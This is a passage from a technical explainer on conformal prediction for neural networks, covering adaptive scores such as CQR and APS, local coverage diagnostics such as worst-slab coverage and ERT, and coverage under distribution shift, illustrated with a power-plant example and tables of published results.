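| 1 and 1 | 1.93 | ±1.93 | 95% | 48% | 1.93 |
| 1 and 6 | 1.59 | ±1.59 and ±9.56 | 89% | 99.9% | 2.39 |

Marginal coverage is 90% in every row. Only the ratio of the two σ values matters. If σ is the same for both groups, the intervals are the same as with a constant margin and miss more than half of the outcomes in hot hours.

The correct spreads don't give the narrowest intervals on average, so average width is a poor guide for choosing σ. Deutschmann, Rigotti and Rodríguez Martínez (2023) also point out in *Adaptive Conformal Regression with Jackknife+ Rescaled Scores* that ideal intervals can be wider on average than constant ones. Unlike average width, the interval score ranks the correct spreads first.

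The margin for hard hours becomes much more stable. With 100 calibration hours and correct spreads, it lies between 4.4 and 5.6 megawatts for the middle 80% of calibration sets, compared with 3.8 to 7.7 megawatts when it is calculated from the hard hours alone.

### Dividing by the spread of predictions

For an ensemble or a dropout network, σ(x) can be the standard deviation of the predictions, with or without the predicted noise. Leaving out the noise can distort how σ(x) varies between inputs, as well as its size. Suppose the noise in the example is 1 megawatt in easy hours and 3 in hard ones, while the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere. Using only the standard deviation of the predictions then gives a constant margin. Including the noise gives total standard deviations of 1.12 and 3.04, which are close to the right ratio.

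A spread estimated from only a few predictions is also noisy, which widens the intervals. Suppose all inputs are equally hard, and five members' predictions vary as much as the errors do. Dividing normal errors by the standard deviation of five predictions gives scores that follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose heavier tails raise q from 1.645 to 2.13. The intervals are then 22% wider on average than intervals with a constant margin, with no benefit. With 30 predictions, they are only about 2% wider.

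*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger, 2026) tested the spread of 30 predictions on simulated fusion experiments, in which X-rays compress a small fuel capsule. The network uses an image of the capsule to estimate how uneven the compression was. It is a diffusion model, so its answer varies slightly at random each time. It had 90,000 training images, with another 1,315 for calibration and 1,315 for testing.

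They compared the spread with a measure that needs no repeated predictions. It reduces each image to six numbers, learns which matter most for the outcome, and finds the 30 most similar training images. σ(x) is the standard deviation of those images' true outcomes. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) had introduced scores of this kind, on the reasoning that predictions should be more accurate where neighbours' outcomes agree.

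The table gives the median width for two kinds of unevenness, with the middle half of the widths in brackets. The nominal level is 90%.

| Score | Width, pole against equator | Coverage | Width, one-sided | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error alone | 0.152 | 89.8% | 0.121 | 89.8% |
| Error / spread of 30 predictions | 0.144 (0.119–0.174) | 90.5% | 0.112 (0.079–0.141) | 89.0% |
| Error / spread of neighbours' outcomes | 0.152 (0.126–0.179) | 88.4% | 0.113 (0.084–0.140) | 88.6% |

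With calibration and test sets of this size, observed coverage has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so all six results are consistent with 90%. Interval widths varied considerably under both adaptive scores, but the median width fell by at most 7%. A lower median doesn't guarantee a lower average, because the widest intervals may have widened.

Lei-Cramer and colleagues found that the neighbours' outcomes worked slightly better where training data were scarce, and the spread of predictions worked better where data were plentiful but the network was less accurate. The neighbour method also suits networks that always give the same prediction for a given input. But neighbours' outcomes may differ simply because the true function is steep near that input, which would make the intervals wide even where the network predicts the function perfectly.

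### Conformalised quantile regression

Instead of predicting a centre and a spread, a network can learn the two ends of the interval directly. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, combined this with a conformal step, and the method is usually known as CQR. For the upper end of a 90% interval, the network learns a value u(x) by minimising the following loss:

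loss = 0.95 (y − u) if y is above u, and 0.05 (u − y) otherwise

An outcome above u adds 19 times as much loss per unit of distance as one below it. As with the interval score, this makes the expected loss lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above u. The lower end l(x) uses the same loss with the weights swapped, and one network can produce both ends.

Quantile networks have no guarantee of coverage on new data, and Romano and colleagues found that their raw intervals can cover far too few outcomes. The conformal step then corrects them like any other set of intervals:

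score = max(l(x) − y, y − u(x))

interval = l(x) − q to u(x) + q

CQR adds the same amount to each side of every interval, whereas dividing by a spread multiplies all widths by the same factor. Which correction is better depends on the network's mistake. Suppose a quantile network in the power-plant example makes every interval half as wide as it should be, extending 0.82 megawatts to each side in easy hours and 2.47 in hard ones. Doubling the widths would correct this exactly, but CQR adds 0.92 megawatts to each side, which gives 92% coverage in easy hours and only 74% in hard ones. If the network had instead made every interval too narrow by the same amount, CQR's correction would be exactly right.

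Romano and colleagues illustrated CQR with random forests on simulated data that had uneven scatter and some outliers. All three methods they compared covered between 91% and 92% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. Intervals with a constant margin were 2.91 wide. Dividing errors by an estimate of their local size reduced the average width to 2.86, and CQR reduced it to 1.99. Across 11 real datasets, they concluded that CQR gave shorter intervals than the competing methods. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that CQR also typically gave shorter intervals than a variant by Kivaranovic and colleagues.

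CQR was also the strongest competitor to conformalised dropout in the tests in *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization*. Each of the 20 runs per dataset used only 562 training, 188 calibration and 250 test cases, and the nominal level was 80%. The dropout method started with the range between two quantiles of the dropout predictions, then moved those quantiles outwards until the intervals covered 80% of the calibration outcomes. The table gives average coverage, with average width in brackets.

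| Dataset | Constant margin | CQR | Raw dropout | Conformalised dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 87% (1.05) | 81% (0.76) | 67% (0.61) | 81% (0.84) |
| Graphics-chip performance | 85% (0.65) | 80% (0.74) | 53% (0.52) | 77% (0.93) |
| Superconductors | 79% (1.12) | 81% (1.00) | 45% (0.45) | 80% (1.09) |
| Blog comments | 83% (0.32) | 81% (0.51) | 50% (0.30) | 80% (0.64) |
| News popularity | 83% (0.91) | 74% (0.35) | 68% (0.45) | 81% (0.62) |

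The conformal step repaired dropout's coverage, but the resulting intervals were wider than CQR's on all five datasets and wider than the constant margin's on the graphics-chip and blog data. The dropout pattern may still have been right on those two datasets, because a constant margin can have a small average width while missing most outcomes at hard inputs.

Some of the coverage figures are too far from 80% to be due to chance. An average over 20 runs should have a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, but the constant margin covered 87% on the concrete data and conformalised dropout covered 77% on the graphics-chip data. Conformalised dropout may fall short because moving the quantiles outwards can never extend an interval beyond the smallest and largest dropout predictions. If these are too close together, no setting reaches 80%. Multiplying the spread by a factor has no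 such limit. CQR's narrow intervals on the popularity data also deserve little weight, since coverage there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 18 points, nearly five times the theoretical value.

### Distance from the training data

A network is often less accurate on inputs unlike those it trained on. The last hidden layer, from which Lin and colleagues learn a distance between inputs, can also show how far an input is from the training data. If d(x) is the average distance there from x to its k nearest training points, the score is

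score = |y − f(x)| / d(x)

This method requires one trained network and no repeated predictions. Distance is not measured in units of error, but q converts it to them. Distance-weighted calibration also uses nearby points, but it takes them from the scarce calibration data, whereas d(x) uses the training data.

*Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues, 2022) applied this score to networks that predict molecular energies. On QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small organic molecules, it compared the score with the spread of four ordinary networks and of four networks with dropout. At nominal levels of 68% and 95%, the ordinary ensemble's coverage was off by 13 and 12 percentage points, and the dropout ensemble's by 18 points at both levels. The conformal intervals' coverage was within three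 points of nominal. But the comparison left the ensembles uncorrected, so it doesn't establish that distance is a better measure of difficulty than spread.

In a second comparison, Hu and colleagues measured distance either in the network's last layer or between the original descriptions of the molecules, with a conformal step in both cases. The two distances gave nearly the same average width at the 68% level, about 0.044 electronvolts. Intervals based on the last layer were 10% narrower at the 95% level and 27% narrower at the 99% level. The similarity the network had learned was better at separating molecules with very large errors from the rest. The study did not include a constant margin, so the total gain from using distance is unknown.

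Distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how noisy its outcome is. Distance therefore suits energies from a quantum-mechanical calculation, which have almost no noise. In the power-plant example, it would help only if hot hours also lay further from the training data. If hot weather is common but erratic, d(x) could be small where the errors are large.

### Label sets that adapt to the input

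Classifiers face the same problem when one probability threshold applies to every input. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, proposed a score that ranks the labels first. It is known as APS, for adaptive prediction sets:

score(x, y) = total probability of all labels more probable than y + u × probability of y

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each case. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q.

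If the network's probabilities are correct, these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every input, hard or easy. The same q is therefore right for every input, just as a single factor is right for every input when errors are divided by the correct spread. Suppose the probabilities are correct, the nominal level is 90%, and 80% of patients are easy to diagnose while the other 20% are hard.

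| | Easy patients | Hard patients |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of five diagnoses | 96%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% |
| One probability threshold | 1 label, 96% coverage | 3 labels, 75% coverage |
| APS | 0.94 labels on average, 90% coverage | 4 labels, 90% coverage |

APS gives hard patients the extra label they need, and the average set grows from 1.40 to 1.55 labels. But it also gives one in 16 easy patients an empty set, which serves only to lower their coverage from 96% to 90%. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) objects to aiming for exactly 90% coverage in tasks where a perfect model would have high accuracy. If the image fully determined the label, an ideal method of this kind would return the correct label 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

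In practice, estimated probabilities are only approximately correct. Romano and colleagues simulated data with ten labels and estimated coverage in the worst region of inputs they could find. With the true probabilities, APS kept its coverage there, while the alternatives fell clearly below 90%. With probabilities from a random forest, APS fell only slightly below 90%. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that APS tends to spread coverage more evenly than other conformal scores, even when the probabilities are imperfect.

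With many labels, the small probabilities at the end of the list are mostly noise, and APS adds them all up. A regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty to labels far down the ranking:

penalty = λ × max(rank of y − k, 0)

In Boman's benchmark, a network's prediction sets for ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, averaged 15.5 labels with APS and 9.9 with RAPS over a range of nominal levels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the RAPS penalty made the sets larger, at 1.35 labels compared with 1.19 for APS. Boman also found that APS gave smaller sets when u was fixed near zero, and pointed out that the coverage guarantee does not require u to be random.

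A penalty on rank can't identify hard images if the network's probabilities don't reflect their difficulty. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two photographs. The network's confidence was 1.0 for one and 0.998 for the other, but it ranked the second photograph's true label 27th.

Their remedy uses information that the network discards when it turns its raw label scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Only differences between raw scores affect the result, so raw scores of 12 and 2 give the same probabilities as 22 and 12. The following quantity, called the negative free energy, keeps the overall level:

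−F(x) = log Σ exp(raw score of label k)

It is about 12 for the first pair and 22 for the second, and it was 32.5 and 14.1 for the two photographs. The method multiplies each conformal score by a smooth, always positive version of −F(x), which makes the threshold stricter where the raw scores are high. The table shows the average number of labels per set with APS before and after this change, over ten trials.

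| Nominal level | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.17 → 3.16 | 1.60 → 1.66 | 7.56 → 7.11 |
| 95% | 6.91 → 6.49 | 3.99 → 3.84 | 14.28 → 12.98 |
| 99% | 25.79 → 22.90 | 39.08 → 32.93 | 46.81 → 40.73 |

The gain is 11% to 16% at the 99% level, but on two of the three datasets there is almost none at 90%. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not force the overall level of the raw scores to follow difficulty. Whether that level follows difficulty in a given network needs to be checked on held-out data.

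### When the learned pattern is wrong

Overfitting can make a network's training errors smallest where its errors on new data are largest. For example, if the training set contains few hot hours, the network may memorise them, and a difficulty estimate learned from its training errors then gives hot hours intervals that are too narrow. One way to avoid this is to divide the training set into parts, predict each part with a network trained on the others, and learn the difficulty estimate from those errors.

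Deutschmann and colleagues compared two ways of estimating σ(x) in small-data problems. Both averaged the errors of the ten most similar cases, taken from either the training set or the calibration set. Using calibration errors directly breaks exchangeability, so they used a jackknife+ scheme. This scheme guarantees only 90% coverage at a nominal 95%, but its observed coverage was 95% to 96%.

They also tested the distance-weighted method of Lin and colleagues, which they retuned because the original version gave mostly infinite intervals. Each table cell gives the average width, followed by the rank correlation between width and actual error.

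| Task and calibration points | σ from training errors | σ from calibration errors | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug clearance, 60 | 190, 0.39 | 190, 0.37 | 220, 0.1 |
| Drug solubility, 400 | 5.0, 0.18 | 5.3, 0.09 | 5.2, 0.07 |
| Antibody binding, 2,000 | 4.6, 0.01 | 4.5, 0.05 | 7.6, 0.00 |
| Antibody binding, 10,000 | 4.6, 0.01 | 4.5, 0.05 | 5.5, 0.05 |

With 60 calibration points, both rescaled scores tracked the errors much better than distance weighting did. The true gap in width may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers replaced infinite intervals with the largest calibration error. On the antibody data, the pattern from training errors was almost unrelated to the real errors, which Deutschmann and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting. But training errors gave the best pattern for drug solubility.

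Even a correct average error can give the wrong width. Suppose the error is always 1 in one group, while in another it is 0 in 80% of cases and 5 in the rest. The average error is 1 in both, so dividing by it changes nothing. A margin of 1 covers 90% of all outcomes if the groups are equally large, but 100% in the first group and 80% in the second. Deutschmann and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network to predict handwritten digits as numbers, since mistaking one digit for another causes occasional large errors. Directly learning the ends of the interval avoids this problem in principle.

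Values of σ near zero cause a different failure. Hu and colleagues warn that an ensemble's spread can approach zero for inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the spreads in the power-plant example are correct except in 12% of hours, where they are a hundred times too small. Almost every interval in those hours misses unless q is very large, so q must rise from 1.645 to about 21 to keep misses to 10% of outcomes overall. Where the spreads are correct, the margin is then ±21 megawatts in easy hours and ±63 in hard ones.

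Adding a constant γ to the denominator limits the damage:

score = |y − f(x)| / (γ + σ(x))

With γ = 0.5, the ordinary margins in this example fall to ±2.1 and ±4.9, but the affected hours have only about 49% coverage. When nothing is wrong with the spreads, the constant makes the intervals less adaptive, which would lower coverage in hard hours from 90% to 81%. Lei-Cramer and colleagues also describe this constant but left it out of their fusion experiment.

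Another mistake is to calculate the scores differently for calibration cases and new cases. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023) combines conformal inference with a version of dropout that stops repeating predictions once their variance settles. As printed, its algorithms calculate the calibration scores from the ordinary network but build the new intervals or label sets from averaged dropout predictions. The calibration scores and new scores are then not exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Using dropout in both steps would restore it.

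### Choosing a score with few calibration points

A finite 90% interval now requires at least nine calibration points in the whole set rather than in each group. But small sets are sensitive to extreme scores. With 19 points, q is the second-largest score. If the spread is a hundred times too small in 5% of hours, about a quarter of 19-hour calibration sets contain at least two such hours, and the intervals from those sets are likely to be far too wide everywhere. With 99 points, the same problem affects about 3% of calibration sets. The constant γ is therefore most useful when calibration data are scarce.

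CQR's single margin is also preferable to separate margins for the two ends when there are few calibration points. Separate margins help with lopsided errors, but each end of a 90% interval may then miss only 5% of outcomes, so the interval needs at least 19 calibration points to be finite.

The source of the difficulty should guide the choice of score:

- If some outcomes are noisier than others, a predicted noise variance or CQR can learn this from the training data.
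- If errors come mainly from unfamiliar inputs, an ensemble's spread or the distance in the last layer is more suitable.
- If only one network is available and it gives no spread, distance and neighbours' outcomes still work.

The researcher can choose the nonconformity score before calibration, using cases held out from the training data, so that the coverage guarantee still holds. To compare the candidates, including one that gives a constant margin, the researcher builds intervals with each on the held-out cases and compares their interval scores.

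The remaining decision is how many cases to keep for calibration. Hu and colleagues suggest using ten neighbours for distance scores and a tenth of the held-out data for calibration, but warn that these defaults may not suit datasets of fewer than 100 to 1,000 points. A tenth of 300 cases is 30, which would give coverage a standard deviation of about five percentage points across calibration sets. Keeping 99 would reduce this to three points, but leave 69 fewer cases that could help the network learn which inputs are hard.

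## Checking whether coverage holds locally

Every score in the previous section gives 90% coverage on average, even if its widths don't match the difficulty of individual inputs. That match depends on the conditional coverage p(x) at each input x. The same input rarely recurs, so a tester has to pool results from similar inputs. The diagnostics below differ mainly in their definition of similarity.

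These measures need only the finished intervals and a set of test cases, so they work equally well for an ensemble, a dropout network and a conformal method. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) applied them to a quantile network's intervals before and after conformalisation. Zhou and colleagues assessed three non-conformal methods and six conformal ones.

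The check uses no calibration data, because it doesn't change the intervals. But it needs far more test cases than a check of marginal coverage does. In the power-plant example, 100 test hours include about ten hot ones. That is usually enough to detect the single margin's 48% coverage in hot hours, but not to tell 80% coverage from 90%. Even with 1,000 test hours, the standard error of the coverage estimate for hot hours is about three percentage points. A tester who doesn't already suspect hot weather needs more data still, to search for the conditions where coverage is low.

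### Coverage by group

The simplest diagnostic divides the test cases into groups and measures coverage in each. If no natural groups exist, researchers often let a clustering algorithm form groups of cases with similar inputs. A common summary is the average gap over G groups:

coverage gap = (1/G) Σ |coverage in group g − (1 − α)|

For the single margin at the power plant, coverage is about 95% in easy hours and 48% in hard ones. The average gap from 90% is 23 percentage points if the two groups count equally. Weighting the groups by size reduces it to 8.4 points, because only a tenth of the hours are hard. The weighted figure is the average distance between p(x) and 90% over all hours. Some studies instead report the coverage of the worst group.

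Chance alone produces coverage gaps, as it does with ECE. Even if true coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, the measured coverage of a group of 250 cases will differ from 90% by 1.5 points on average. The groups also have to separate easy cases from hard ones, and clusters based on many features may not do this if only one feature affects difficulty.

Grouping by the outcome instead of the input is misleading. Even perfect 90% intervals miss some outcomes, mostly extreme ones, so a group of extreme outcomes can have zero coverage.

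### Coverage by interval width

If coverage is 90% at every input, it is also 90% among cases with narrow intervals and among cases with wide ones. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* uses this to define the size-stratified coverage violation, which is the largest gap between actual and target coverage in any group when label sets are grouped by size. In the earlier example with one probability threshold for all patients, the one-label sets had 96% coverage and the three-label sets had 75%, so the violation is 15 percentage points.

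Feldman and colleagues avoid the grouping by measuring how strongly width and coverage depend on each other. They prove that the two are independent if coverage is the same at every input. One of their measures is the Pearson correlation between an interval's width and whether it contains the outcome. The other, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), also detects nonlinear relationships.

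In one simulation, 20% of cases belonged to a minority group with noisier outcomes. A quantile network's 90% intervals covered 80% of outcomes in the majority and 68% in the minority, with average widths of 1.55 and 6.45. The network correctly gave the minority wider intervals, but they were not wide enough to reach 90% coverage. If all the widths within each group were equal, the correlation between an interval's width and whether it covered the outcome would be about −0.12.

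Feldman and colleagues also added the correlation to the training loss as a penalty. In the same simulation, coverage rose to 86% and 83%. But intervals can get worse even when the correlation falls. On the ship-propulsion data, after a conformal step, the penalty reduced the correlation by 77%, but the intervals became nearly three times as wide and a separate measure of uneven coverage got 77% worse. This may be because variation in width unrelated to coverage also lowers the correlation.

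None of the width-based measures can detect uneven coverage when the margin is constant, because every interval then has the same width.

### The worst slab

Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, proposed searching for the region with the worst coverage. A slab is the set of inputs between two parallel boundaries:

slab = {x : a ≤ v·x ≤ b}

The direction v determines which combination of inputs the slab restricts. For example, if v has a nonzero component only for temperature, the slab is a range of temperatures. The search typically tries 1,000 random directions and finds the slab with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a fraction δ of the test cases.

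The lowest value found is too pessimistic, because the search also picks out slabs that had bad luck. The possible error is of the order of

√(d log n / (δn))

for d inputs and n test cases, though a limited number of directions keeps it from growing indefinitely with d. Even when coverage is 90% in every slab, the lowest observed figure will normally be well below that.

One remedy is to find the worst slab on one part of the test data and measure its coverage on another. Zhou and colleagues found that coverage measured this way was often close to the nominal level. They suspected that this method missed real failures, so they mainly used the pessimistic version. But their result could also mean that many of the slabs had looked bad only by chance.

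Slab coverage is more useful for comparing methods on the same test cases, since searching for the worst slab lowers every method's result. In a simulation, Cauchois and colleagues found that it ranked methods in the same order as true conditional coverage did. On ImageNet, worst-slab coverage was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for APS than for a method with one threshold for all images.

### Predicting which intervals miss

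Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the problem into a prediction task. If coverage is 90% at every input, the input contains no information about which intervals will miss, and nobody can do better than to predict a 90% chance of coverage every time. If a classifier does do better on new cases, coverage must differ from 90% somewhere. They call the size of its advantage the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. The steps are:

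1. Mark each test case 1 if its interval contains the outcome and 0 if not.
2. Divide the test cases at random into five parts.
3. Train a classifier on four of the parts to predict the mark from the input.
4. On the fifth part, measure how much better the classifier's predictions are than the constant 1 − α.
5. Repeat this with each part left out in turn, and average the results.

The recommended version, L₁-ERT, uses only whether the classifier predicts coverage above or below 90%, so each case adds one of four amounts to the total. The constant prediction always scores zero.

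| Classifier's prediction | Interval contains the outcome | Interval misses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage above 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Coverage below 90% | −0.1 | +0.9 |

Suppose the classifier learns to separate hot hours from the rest at the power plant. In easy hours it predicts coverage above 90%, and the average score is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.05. In hard hours it predicts coverage below 90%, and the average score is 0.52 × 0.9 − 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.42. The overall average, computed from unrounded values, is 0.084, which equals the average distance between p(x) and 90%.

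A worse classifier can only lower this figure. At any input x, the expected score is |p(x) − 0.9| if the classifier is on the correct side of 90%, and the same amount with a minus sign if it is on the wrong side. For any classifier h fixed before the scoring, therefore,

expected L₁-ERT(h) ≤ average of |p(X) − (1 − α)|

If the classifier misclassified half of the hot hours as easy, the result would fall from 0.084 to 0.042. So the measure is a lower bound on the violation, apart from chance variation in the test set.

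This property would not hold if the classifier were scored on its own training cases. A classifier that had memorised every mark would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for any intervals with 90% coverage, including perfect ones.

Another version, L₂-ERT, compares squared errors and estimates the average of (p(X) − (1 − α))². It requires accurate probabilities from the classifier. If the true coverage at an input is 85% and the classifier predicts 80%, its expected squared error is the same as that of a constant prediction of 90%, so the input adds nothing to the L₂-ERT estimate. The same input adds the full 0.05 to the L₁-ERT estimate, because the classifier correctly predicts coverage below 90%.

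With raw intervals, both versions also measure errors in marginal coverage. A method with 80% coverage at every input has a true average deviation of 0.10 from the 90% target, even though its coverage doesn't vary. Conformalising the intervals first, or replacing the target with the method's own average coverage, isolates the local variation.

### A test with a known answer

Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics on artificial data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. The standard deviation of the outcome rose from 0.5 in the middle of that input's range to 2.5 at the edges. One set of intervals, which used a constant conformal margin based on 3,000 calibration points, covered nearly every outcome in the middle but only about two-thirds at the edges. Its true average deviation from 90% coverage was 0.098. The other set used the true quantiles, so its coverage was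 exactly 90% everywhere. The table shows the results with 1,500 test points.

| Diagnostic | Constant margin | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| L₂-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Average gap over clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage of the worst cluster | 87% | 88% |
| Coverage of the worst slab | 74% | 79% |
| Correlation of width and coverage | 0.000 | 0.019 |

L₁-ERT recovered 93% of the true deviation. For the ideal intervals it was −0.005, which is consistent with zero because its standard error with 1,500 points is about 0.3/√1500, or 0.008.

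The clusters failed because they mixed easy and hard inputs. The study's rule gives about six clusters for 1,500 points, or about 250 points in each. With clusters that size, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.015, so it could explain both cluster gaps.

Slab coverage indicated failure in both cases. Each slab had to contain at least 150 points, so the standard error was at most 2.4 percentage points. The 79% for the ideal intervals is 4.5 standard errors below 90%. That would be overwhelming evidence of undercoverage in a slab chosen in advance, but here it resulted from searching through thousands of slabs. Slab coverage was still misleading for the ideal intervals with 50,000 test points.

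### The choice of classifier

A better classifier finds more of the violation. Braun and colleagues compared seven classifiers on eight real regression datasets, using conformal intervals with a constant margin. The true violation is unknown for real data, so the table gives each classifier's result as a percentage of the highest value that any classifier reached on the same dataset at any test size.

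| Classifier | L₁-ERT found | L₂-ERT found | Seconds per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL (pretrained network) | 73% | 54% | 16.0, with a graphics processor |
| RealTabPFN (pretrained network) | 72% | 50% | 9.2, with a graphics processor |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 70% | 49% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 69% | 46% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67% | 37% | 4.4 |
| Extra trees | 67% | 30% | 3.4 |
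| Clusters | 34% | 11% | 0.2 |

The percentages are averages over all test sizes, including small ones, which is partly why even the best classifier is far below 100%. The highest value may also be partly due to luck. The ranking is more informative than the percentages themselves, and here avoiding clusters mattered much more for L₁-ERT than the choice among good classifiers. The study recommends LightGBM as the default because it is fast and finds almost as much as the best classifiers.

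Braun and colleagues then used the measure to compare conformal methods. The table shows L₁-ERT in percentage points for three of them on six single-outcome datasets, at a nominal level of 90%. Average widths are in brackets.

| Dataset | Constant margin | Error / predicted spread | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 4.6 (1.39) | 1.8 (1.35) | 5.0 (1.50) |
| Bank simulation | 9.8 (0.81) | 1.4 (0.91) | 5.3 (0.80) |
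| Computer activity | 9.6 (1.14) | 3.7 (1.13) | 5.6 (1.07) |
| House prices | 5.8 (1.63) | 2.2 (1.62) | 5.3 (1.64) |
| Miami house prices | 8.4 (0.98) | 3.3 (0.87) | 6.6 (0.89) |
| Sulphur recovery | 5.3 (1.49) | 4.7 (1.43) | 4.7 (1.36) |

Dividing residuals by a predicted spread gave clearly the most even coverage on five datasets. CQR often gives short intervals, but its coverage was sometimes hardly more even than a constant margin's. Comparing average widths would not have shown these differences. On the bank data, the intervals based on predicted spread were the widest of the three, but their measured deviation was a seventh of the constant margin's.

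### Separating undercoverage from overcoverage

An average deviation of 0.05 could come from intervals that are too narrow, which may be dangerous, or too wide, which is only wasteful. ERT can be split into undercoverage and overcoverage to separate the two. Braun and colleagues checked this split by testing ideal 90% intervals against a target of 80%, and the whole deviation of about 0.10 correctly appeared as overcoverage.

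Zhou and colleagues make this distinction central to their own method, Conformal Prediction Assessment. It also trains a classifier to predict whether intervals contain their outcomes, then adjusts its probabilities to agree better with observed frequencies. Writing η(x) for the predicted coverage at x, the Conditional Validity Index (CVI) is the average distance from the nominal level, which is the sum of two parts:

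undercoverage = average of max(0, (1 − α) − η(x))

overcoverage = average of max(0, η(x) − (1 − α))

If marginal coverage is exactly 90%, the shortfalls and excesses cancel, so the two parts are equal. Each is 0.042 for the single margin at the power plant. The split is therefore most informative for raw intervals, whose marginal coverage can be wrong. For conformal intervals, it is more useful to report the share of inputs with too little coverage and the average shortfall among them. At the power plant, 10% of inputs have too little coverage, by an average of 42 percentage points. This is a severe problem in a few hours, but a mild problem in most hours could have the same CVI.

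CVI is not a lower bound, because it treats the classifier's probabilities as correct instead of testing them against the constant. It can therefore indicate a failure where there is none, as well as miss a real one. If true coverage is 90% everywhere but the predictions vary around it with a standard deviation of three percentage points, CVI is about 0.024 when it should be zero. The printed algorithm for choosing between methods also calculates CVI on the same cases used to train the classifier, which could add to this error.

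The index is still good at ranking methods. In four simulated settings with 2,000 cases each, Zhou and colleagues used half of the cases to build intervals with nine methods and the other half to assess them. They compared the methods' ranking by CVI with their ranking by true conditional coverage. The rank correlation, which gave more weight to pairs of methods with large differences, was between 0.78 and 0.90. CVI's top three methods included, on average, between 58% and 92% of the true top three, depending on the setting. The lowest figure came from a setting where several methods performed almost equally well.

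On real data about hourly bicycle hire, intervals with a constant margin had 90% marginal coverage. But the classifier showed that coverage fell below 60% in rush hours, particularly on warm days, while the intervals were too wide at night. This suggested using methods that adapt the width. CQR had the best CVI, followed by division by a predicted spread and then the constant margin. CQR's intervals were also a third narrower than the constant margin's, with an average width of 156 hires compared with 235.

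### Failures that the check can miss

A value near zero shows only that this classifier found no violation in these test cases. Logistic regression ranked the methods badly in one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, where the outcome depended on the inputs in a complicated way. It can only separate inputs with high and low coverage with a straight boundary, so it could not isolate the regions where the intervals failed.

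A clearly negative ERT means that the classifier predicted worse than the constant, not that coverage is especially even. For APS-style label sets on pictures of clothing, Braun and colleagues obtained −0.26 with a version of ERT that heavily penalises over-confident probabilities, but 0.165 with L₁-ERT. The classifier's probabilities were usually on the correct side of 90% but too extreme.

A high value also needs careful interpretation when the outcome has almost no noise. If a picture determines its label, a fixed prediction set either contains that label or doesn't, so coverage at each picture is 100% or 0%. With 90% marginal coverage, the true average deviation is then 0.18 for every method that doesn't use randomness. In such tasks, ERT measures how well a classifier can predict the misses from the picture, which is still useful.

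The size of the test set limits what even a perfect classifier can detect. Zhou and colleagues recommend at least 400 cases for the assessment, but with 400 the standard error of L₁-ERT is still 0.015. Suppose a method has 80% coverage in the hottest tenth of hours and 91% in the rest, which makes the true average deviation from the 90% target about 0.02. With 1,500 test hours, that is 2.6 standard errors above zero if the classifier separates the two groups perfectly, and less if it doesn't. Coverage measured directly in the 150 hot hours would be about four standard errors below the target. Groups that matter for safety should therefore have their own coverage test, and the classifier should be used to look for failures that nobody anticipated.

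No test can rule out a failure in a region that contains no test cases, for the same reason that no method can guarantee coverage at every input. For larger regions, the tester can find out whether the check would detect a failure by changing some of the marks in a chosen region from covered to missed, for example enough to lower coverage there from 90% to 80%, and running the whole procedure again. If ERT hardly changes, the original value near zero was no evidence against a real failure of that size.

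## When new data differ from the calibration data

The methods and checks so far assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. In practice, they may come from a hotter summer, another hospital or a new family of molecules. The rank argument then fails at its first step, which requires each of 20 hours to be equally likely to be the new one. If the new hour comes from a heatwave, the hottest of the 20 is the most likely to be the new one. Hot hours tend to have larger errors, so the new error ranks among the two largest more than 10% of the time.

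In the power-plant example, the single margin of 1.93 megawatts came from calibration data in which 10% of hours were hard. The table shows the margin's coverage when the share of hard hours changes but the errors within each group stay the same.

| Share of hard hours in new data | Coverage of ±1.93 | Margin needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | ±1.64 |
| 10% | 90% | ±1.93 |
| 30% | 81% | ±2.95 |
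| 50% | 71% | ±3.85 |
| 100% | 48% | ±4.93 |

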